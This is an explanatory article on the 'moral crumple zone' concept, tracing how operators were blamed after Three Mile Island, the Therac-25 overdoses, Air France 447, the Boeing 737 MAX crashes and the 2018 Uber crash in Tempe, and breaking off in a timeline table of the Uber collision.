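# Moral crumple zones: human operators who take the blame when automated systems fail

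## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the moral or legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This is usually the operator closest to the machine, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a technician at a control panel, or a driver in a car that steers itself. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, introduced the term in the mid-2010s while working at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. She borrowed it from car design, where the crumple zone is the part of the car's body that folds in a collision to keep the force from reaching the people inside. An operator who takes the blame likewise protects the machine's reputation.

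### From autopilot lawsuits to a general term

The idea grew out of a study that Elish wrote with Tim Hwang, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), which traced how American courts and regulators dealt with aircraft autopilots as these became standard equipment. The press of the period gave the machine much of the credit for flying. When an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under fully automatic control in 1947, a magazine reporter described an electronic "Brain" at work while the crew played cards and read books. Legal responsibility, however, mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the makers of the equipment.

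A federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish and Hwang, courts have applied it whether the pilot used the autopilot, ignored it, used it wrongly or acted on faulty information from it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the autopilot's maker escaped liability for an unguarded switch because its manual warned about accidental operation. A jury did find against the manufacturer in *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, where there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, and the verdict survived appeal. But a crash usually destroys that kind of evidence, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against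 autopilot makers.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, turned this legal observation into a general concept. She shifted the focus from the law to how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, though she expects those perceptions to reach courts through news coverage and accident reports. The concept has three parts.

One is limited control. The operator may have some control but lacks the information, time, authority or means to change what the system does before harm occurs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a guide to the ethics of crisis-management technology, gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category with no means of checking it. Such a person is a nominal supervisor, someone who formally oversees the system regardless of what they can do in practice.

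Another part is that blame goes to the nearest operator rather than to the designers, managers and regulators who shaped the situation earlier and from further away. The last part is that the technology keeps its good reputation. If everyone agrees that the operator was at fault, the obvious remedy is to retrain or replace the operator, and the design stays the same.

The complaint that human operators take the blame when automated systems fail is older than the term "moral crumple zone". *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI military teams, traces it to work on human error by Dekker, Reason, Woods and others since the 1980s.

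### Scapegoats, sponges, many hands and gaps

Elish insists that the term means more than scapegoating. A scapegoat can be anyone, even someone who had no part in the event, and there is usually an accuser who stands to gain. A moral crumple zone can form without an accuser who plans it. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish attributed the problem to how automated systems divide control. An autopilot that disengages whenever its sensors fail tends to leave a human at the controls at the moment of the crash, even if no one intended it.

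Elish and Hwang had earlier used the term "liability sponge" for an operator who absorbs liability for actions spread across a whole system. "Moral crumple zone" adds the idea that absorbing this liability protects something else.

The problem of many hands is different from a moral crumple zone. Helen Nissenbaum used the phrase in a 1996 article on accountability and computers for cases in which so many people contribute to a system that no single one seems answerable for the result. A responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, is the more extreme case in which a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any human for it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises a scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that splits the gap into four: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome morally, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody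 in a position to prevent the harm.

The same accident can produce both a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves enough blame to account for the harm, and a moral crumple zone, in which one person receives too much. After a death, families, reporters and officials want somebody to answer for it, and a machine cannot do that in a way that satisfies them. The engineers made their choices years earlier, in teams, in another city. The operator was present, had a formal duty to supervise, and probably did or failed to do something in the last few seconds that a camera or flight recorder captured. Blaming the operator closes the gap in the sense that people stop asking who was responsible.

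Experiments suggest another reason why people tend to blame the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a two-member bank lending team that had done something harmful, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. Across four experiments, each with between 296 and 602 participants, people gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. They did so even when asked to imagine themselves as the human. Perceived autonomy was the explanation that fitted the data. Participants saw the AI as bound by its role and the person as having discretion. These were imagined office scenarios in which both members worked on the same task, so they don't directly test how people judge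 someone whose only job is to watch.

### Why supervising automation is hard

Blaming supervisors is harder to accept because they often cannot do what the role demands. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of checking that the automation works.

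Checking an automated system is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Researchers now use the term automation complacency for the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works without help. Good intentions do not prevent this decline, although the word "complacency" suggests laziness. Requiring operators to keep a written log of readings does not prevent it either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more variables, faster, than a person can follow, checking its decisions as it makes them becomes what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

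Operators also lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skill to run the system by hand, and not find out until the automation fails, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would never acquire those skills. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

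All of these weaknesses affect the handoff, when automation returns control to a human, often suddenly and in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The aviation certification guidance that Elish and Hwang quote requires an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction after recognising it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvring and approach. They knew of no study that supported either figure. A pilot in the cockpit is better prepared than a plant operator arriving for a shift, so the plant and aviation times are not strictly comparable. But an autopilot that allows the three seconds has worked correctly under its certification, so if the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot is left to blame.

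Elish says that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer and that she is not arguing against automation as such. Her concern is who is held responsible for the accidents that remain.

### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started. At first, nobody noticed two further problems. A relief valve had opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained out. The backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

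The operators, surrounded by alarms, concluded that there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The core had too little cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Elish does not dispute that the operators made things worse, but she focuses on what led to their mistake. No instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. It later emerged that they had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves and recording the tests.

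Little of this reached the headlines. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page story headlined "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report on the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the design of the control room only at the end. *Time* titled its article *Human error is to blame*. According to that article, however, the utility was showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to a mixture of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures, which does not fit a story of a company sacrificing its staff.

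It is less clear whether the presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, mainly blamed the operators. Elish quotes a passage in which it judged the equipment good enough that, without "human failures", the accident would have been minor, and she reads this as a defence of the technology at the operators' expense. Yet in the formal findings of its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commission listed human, institutional and mechanical failures together, traced the start of the accident to equipment, and described the operators' training as deficient. Most of the concentrated blame came from the press and the official statements it drew on.

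Of the concept's three parts, the technology's good name fits this case least well. Elish notes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry and became the standard example of a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complex, tightly linked system will eventually produce. But the plant's automation kept some of its reputation. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

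### The Therac-25

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what the operators saw.

At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip, changed it to "e" for electron beam and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed matching settings and a beam ready to fire, so she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained. The display also gave the dose as 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stalled, which until then had only caused delays, so she pressed the key to proceed. Her patient was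 alone in a shielded room with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180, and he died five months after the treatment.

The company's engineers reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message, and a second man received a fatal dose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator would. On 2 May the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective.

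The operator could have been blamed, because she had made a typing error and overridden a warning, and someone had died. But the *New York Times* headline about the accidents that June attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". Elish offers several reasons why the operator was not blamed, and together they explain when to expect a moral crumple zone.

Elish expects the pattern in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes. The Therac-25 story broke late, after the fault had been attributed to the manufacturer. Elish overstates the delay when she puts it at nearly two years and refers to months of inquiries. The newspaper story she cites appeared about one year after the first overdose and seven weeks after the FDA's decision, and Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. But the publicity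 did follow the finding of fault, as Elish's argument requires.

The operators also differed in what they knew. At Three Mile Island they knew that something was badly wrong, so they looked like people who should have fixed it. Elish writes that the Therac-25 operator could learn of the malfunction only from patients in pain. Strictly speaking, the operator in Tyler did know of a malfunction, but she could not know that it was dangerous, because the screen showed an underdose.

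Elish's remaining reason is that the Therac-25 plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed and the design was the problem. That description of Three Mile Island is generous, since a valve there jammed, but the general point holds up better. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of safety research in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that many accidents happen even though every part works as intended. When no part has broken, the most visible failure is that a person did the wrong thing.

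Blaming the computer can also hide people's responsibility. Leveson and Turner say it is misleading to explain the accidents by the software error alone. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but injured nobody, because separate hardware circuits prevented the beam from firing. The company had decided to rely on software for much of that protection in the Therac-25.

### What "could not have prevented it" can mean

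Defenders of an operator often say that he or she could not have prevented the accident. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

In some accidents, the operator physically could not have prevented the accident because they lacked the information, time, authority or means. The first overdose in Tyler is an example. The operator had corrected her mistake, and the screen showed the correction before she first turned the beam on. Her patient felt a second shock when she pressed the key to proceed, but the screen was showing an underdose. Both monitors were out of action, so she could not see or hear that he was hurt.

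Others involve a predictable lapse, in which an attentive person could have prevented the harm but the design of the role made failure likely. The operators at Three Mile Island could have left the pumps running, and a better-trained crew with better instruments probably would have. The pilots of Air France 447 in 2009 and the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash may be later examples.

Sometimes a worker could have prevented the failure and would ordinarily be expected to. Reopening a valve after a test, for example, is a routine part of a maintenance worker's job, and automation doesn't make it unusually hard. Even then, a manager's instruction to cut corners would affect how much the worker is to blame.

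The distinction matters because blame for unintended harm depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so, according to a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises. A nominal supervisor has the obligation by definition, so the dispute is about capacity. Blaming an operator who could not have prevented the harm is a mistake. But an operator who could have prevented it, and would ordinarily be expected to, deserves some blame regardless of how much others deserve, and the term "moral crumple zone" fits that person poorly.

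Blame is hardest to assign when an operator's lapse was predictable. If a hundred careful people do the same job for a year, some of them will miss the one event that matters. Whoever misses it has lapsed, but the people who designed the job could have known that someone would. It seems right to divide the blame between the designers and the operator rather than give the operator all of it. Elish's phrase "limited control" covers both predictable lapses and cases where the operator could not have prevented the failure. Because it doesn't separate the two, the concept is easy to apply but also easy to overextend.

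Deciding which description fits an accident, and whether the blame was proportionate, takes answers to four questions:

- What could the human have done, given the information, time and authority available?
- Who set those limits?
- Who blamed the human: the press, investigators, a court or an employer? A headline and a criminal conviction are very different burdens, and the evidence behind them differs as well.
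- What happened to the others involved, such as the manufacturer, the managers and the regulator?

Elish answers all but the last of the questions for Three Mile Island. She documents blame in print but names no operator, manager or official who was penalized.

### How common is the pattern?

Elish chose her cases, and her evidence of blame consists largely of headlines and news reports. Two accidents that fit the pattern, one that does not, and some early incidents with self-driving cars are enough to show that the pattern exists, but not how often it occurs. She does not claim otherwise, and writes that moral crumple zones are not a property of every complex automated system. Estimating their frequency would require a full set of accidents of some kind, including those in which the manufacturer took the blame, and a judgement about how much control the operator had in each. The closest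 thing in her work with Hwang is a finding by American accident investigators that crew error caused most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. Some of those crews surely had real control, so the finding does not show how often crews were blamed unfairly.

Experiments, unlike headlines, can vary some facts while holding others constant, but their results conflict. The lending-team studies by Nyilasy and colleagues support Elish's argument. So does the research reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), which found that people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles partly responsible for crashes because they thought the occupants should have foreseen possible harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites conflicting studies on whether people blame an automated driver less than a human one.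 Awad and colleagues found that the automated member of a driving team got less blame than the human when both erred, while Franklin and colleagues found that automated drivers got more blame than human drivers in every situation they tested.

The claim that the technology keeps its good reputation has the weakest support. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, finds bias against self-driving vehicles in data from 967 trial judges. According to beSpacific's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, an abstract of an earlier draft, judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one and treated the injuries it caused as more serious. That comparison does not show how the same judges would divide the blame between a self-driving car and a person whose job was to watch it.

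## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots blamed first, companies later

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. It is the second of the two accidents on which Elish built the idea of the moral crumple zone, and the court rulings that followed are a good test of how long such a zone lasts. In 2019, the year she published the idea, French judges dropped the case against Air France and Airbus, which made the aircraft. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter, and the presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots.

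### From autopilot to impact

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330. An A330's pilots move a small sidestick that sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, called normal law, the computers block any command that would stall the aircraft. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. If the computers lose data they need, they change to alternate law, in which a pilot can stall the aircraft.

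France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which a search team raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash. According to the agency's *Final Report* (2012), the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, shortly before the plane crossed a belt of tropical storms, and gave the two copilots no instructions for the crossing. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and the other had 4,479, but the captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy.

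At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The copilot in the right-hand seat said, "I have the controls." The aircraft had begun to roll, and he swung the stick from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, to level the wings. He also pulled it back, and within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height, it could climb so fast only by losing speed.

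The stall warning, a synthetic voice saying "Stall", sounded briefly twice. The other copilot noticed that the airspeed readings had been lost, read out messages from the screen in a disorganised way, and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down to about 6 degrees above horizontal, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

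The original fault, incorrect airspeed readings, was already over. It had lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The wing was meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees, and the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depends on a measurement of that angle, which the computers are designed to reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the measurement became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

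### What the pilots could have done

In the first minute, the crew could have saved the aircraft by doing very little. In alternate law, an A330 stays close to level flight if nobody pushes or pulls the stick, and it needs only moderate corrections to keep its wings level. Air France also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives the crew a nose angle and a thrust setting to hold. Both copilots remarked that the speed readings were lost, but neither called for the procedure.

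It is less clear how long the crew had to recover the aircraft. Elish writes that recovery was "theoretically easily within reach" as long as the aircraft was above 30,000 feet. The BEA thought that by about 2:12, as the aircraft fell through 31,500 feet, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered it. Experts in the criminal case considered it still recoverable at 35,000 feet, which it fell through at about the time the captain entered the cockpit.

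All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was set at low altitude and produced none of the failure messages that filled the screen on Flight 447, and the pilots knew the scenario in advance. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their experience of stalls came from basic training and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the stall warning. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is much smaller.

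Little in the cockpit helped the crew diagnose the problem. The controls had changed mode because the computers detected inconsistent speed measurements, but no message reported the inconsistency. The screen instead listed its consequences one after another. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot flying seems to have feared this. Almost a minute after the continuous stall warning began, he said that he had the impression of speed, and he cut the engines to idle. The flight director, a pair of green bars showing where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and as the stall began, the bars indicated that he should raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. On a dark night, in cloud, neither copilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick.

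Other flights provide the best evidence that some of the crew's lapses were predictable. The BEA studied earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. The investigators concluded that other crews could well ignore the first warning, as this crew did.

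But those other crews kept roughly to their flight path and landed. Surprise explains the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick well enough. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling, but it offered several possibilities, including a fixation on keeping the wings level and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. Holding the nose up through almost a minute of continuous stall warning was a rarer failure than ignoring a short warning. Training and design explain part of that failure, but probably not all of it.

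### An autopilot that worked as certified

For Elish, Flight 447 shows what happens when an autopilot is considered sound if it hands over control within the specified time. The plane's autopilot lost valid speed data, disconnected and sounded an alarm, so by that standard it worked. The crash arose from the interaction between the automation and the crew, which no certificate covers, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

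The American guidance she cites for this applies to small aircraft rather than airliners, so it does not show what regulators required of the A330. The BEA's investigation is better evidence. Certification of an airliner assumes a crew without exceptional skills that has followed a suitable training programme, but the investigators found that nobody had defined how to check whether a programme was suitable. The safety analysis for a loss of airspeed readings in cruise assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then quickly recognise the problem and find the right procedure. On that basis the failure counted as "major", a category below the ones that force urgent action.

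Regulators had considered the interaction between pilot and machine, contrary to what Elish's argument might suggest, but they took it for granted that pilots would do their part. They expected the crew to control the aircraft and to work out what was wrong, and these tasks depended on each other more than they appeared to. On Flight 447, the copilots' failure to control the aircraft made the problem harder to diagnose, and their confusion made the aircraft harder to control.

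Under Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). Elish points out that the rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the control. "Final authority" is an odd description of someone whose commands the computers can block. The rule did not apply in the Flight 447 case, which French courts decided under French criminal law. If it had, it would have placed responsibility first on the captain, who was resting when the emergency began.

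### The blame moves

Before the flight recorders were found, attention centred on the Pitot probes rather than the pilots, and in March 2011 French magistrates placed both Airbus and Air France under formal investigation for manslaughter. Searchers recovered the recorders that May, which provided a detailed record of what the pilots had said and done.

The BEA states that it does not apportion blame, but it summarizes the accident as a sequence of six events, five of which are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. A separate list gives the explanations, including the absence of high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. A journalist who used only the first list would write a story about pilot error.

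According to Elish, American news outlets mostly blamed the pilots of Air France 447. A 2012 CNN report said the pilots did not know how to react and quoted the investigators' phrase "total loss of cognitive control". It did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about icing in the airspeed probes and had begun to replace them. Air France had fitted the new model to a first aircraft two days before the crash. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article about the A320, an earlier Airbus, in which an expert promised that the computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The aviation press was less one-sided. Flying's *The Final Chapter* associated almost all of the events behind the crash with "crew training and expectations", which points at least partly to the people who trained the crew.

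The criminal case against the companies nearly ended several times. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, and a chamber of the appeals court revived it in 2021. At the trial, prosecutors argued that a conviction was "impossible", as Airways recounts. The judges acquitted both companies in April 2023. They found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the deaths, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed ten days later and this time asked for the maximum fine.

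On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each company €225,000, according to the summary of the judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

### The court's reasons

Under French law, a court can convict a company for ordinary negligence that led to a death only indirectly, as long as the causal link is certain. The law requires a graver fault to convict an individual who caused a death indirectly. The Cour d'appel de Paris therefore describes each fault in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its list of faults found, as having contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible.

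The court found four faults by Airbus:

- It had not programmed a message to explain the origin of the failure in the first seconds.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had kept the loss of airspeed in the "major" category. The court held that a "dangerous" rating would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action and would have led to the grounding of the aircraft.
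- It had been slow to pass on what it knew to the airlines, which delayed decisions about training.

Air France's training did not prepare crews for what happened on Flight 447. The airline had also made too little use of reports from its crews, who had repeatedly encountered the same icing in 2008 and 2009.

Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors broke the causal link between any fault of its own and the deaths. The Paris Court of Appeal examined the file and rejected this argument. According to Dawn, the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

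The two courts thus disagreed mainly about whether the crew would have saved the aircraft if the companies had done their part. The investigators' findings support the appeals court well on the missing message, since the copilots spent much of the crucial minute trying to make sense of their screen. The findings on training are more mixed. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, but it doubted that a simulator could reproduce the variety and surprise of a real airspeed failure. Better training would plausibly have saved Flight 447, but calling that "certain" seems too strong.

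Air France's representative, Pascal Weil, told the court that the airline had the means to train crews at high altitude but had "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

"Solely and entirely" also leaves out the European regulator and the crew. According to the BEA, the regulator had analysed the icing incidents itself, confirmed how serious the failure was and decided not to make new probes compulsory. The appeals court attributed the regulator's inaction to Airbus's underestimate, and no regulator stood trial. The court did not rule out that the crew had made errors, but Madec said they "went as far as their abilities allowed".

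Airbus (2026) responded that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. Its statement does not mention that prosecutors sought a conviction on appeal. Simon Ndiaye, a lawyer for Airbus, told reporters that the ruling had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and the case appears to still be pending there. That court will not reconsider the facts. According to Airways, the court can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial.

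### Does Flight 447 still support Elish?

The conviction is compatible with Elish's account, which concerns early public blame rather than court verdicts. The 2012 coverage and the time it took to correct both fit that account. Daniele Lamy, president of the victims' association, said after the verdict that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The French pilots' union SNPL, a party to the case, recalled in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it had long objected to holding the crew solely responsible.

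Her stronger claim, that such accidents leave the technology looking faultless, fits less well. The companies were under criminal investigation before the flight recorders were found, and in 2012 the official investigators criticised the screen messages, the flight director and the design of the stall warning. The appeals court then treated the safety classification itself, which had taken the pilots' response for granted, as a fault. That weakens the argument that only the pilot can have failed once the autopilot has handed over correctly. Elish described how the certification system assigns failure, but a court does not have to accept that system's categories, and the appeals court rejected them only in 2026.

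The technology has kept much of its reputation. Analysts quoted by Insurance Journal did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the crash, and noted that the accident had led to no major technical changes. The main changes were to pilot training and the airspeed sensors.

The penalties were also light. The pilots had died, so no court could punish them, though the blame damaged their reputations and hurt their families. The fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue. No executive faced charges, which disappointed some of the Brazilian families. The evidence supports giving most of the blame to the companies and the regulator, who had years of warnings, and some to the crew, whose response made a survivable fault fatal. Neither the headlines nor the verdict divided the blame this way.

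### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Flight 447 disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane, but in the two 737 MAX crashes it intervened and the pilots had to counteract it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Both aircraft had a new control function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. A pilot could counter the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again after a few seconds.

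Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and correct it within about four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. As with the A330, the safety case depended on pilots diagnosing a fault promptly amid the confusion it caused.

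The Lion Air pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had left it out of their manual. Even so, the crash was not inevitable. A day earlier, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric stabiliser control and landed safely.

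The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the electric control as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still at take-off power, that they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it. They switched the electric control back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Leaving the engines at take-off power was a lapse that made the prescribed remedy much harder to carry out.

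Boeing's first public statements drew attention to maintenance and to whether the crews had followed the checklist. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was still suggesting that the pilots had not completely followed procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said in May that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Blaming the pilots lost credibility much faster than it had after Flight 447. Two crews at different airlines had crashed in the same way within five months, which made individual incompetence a poor explanation. Regulators around the world had also grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

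Boeing dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in stock and benefits. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Later that year Boeing accepted liability in the civil suits over the Ethiopian crash.

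The only person to face criminal trial in the United States was Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had extended MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then negotiated a new agreement without a guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing's original criminal penalty was more than nine hundred times the Paris court's fine against Airbus, but only Airbus has been convicted, and it is still contesting the conviction.

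## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: the safety driver convicted, the company not charged

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Unlike the pilots of Air France 447 and the two 737 MAXs, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, survived and could be prosecuted. Her job was to take over if the system failed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023.

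Vasquez attracts less sympathy than the pilots because she spent much of the trip looking down, apparently at a television show on her phone. This makes the crash a harder test of Elish's idea. Uber's system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the company had removed several safeguards, but Vasquez could very probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

### The last six seconds

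The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. Vasquez, 44, was alone in it. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which federal accident investigators reconstructed it using the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

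The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
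| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to bicycle, in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
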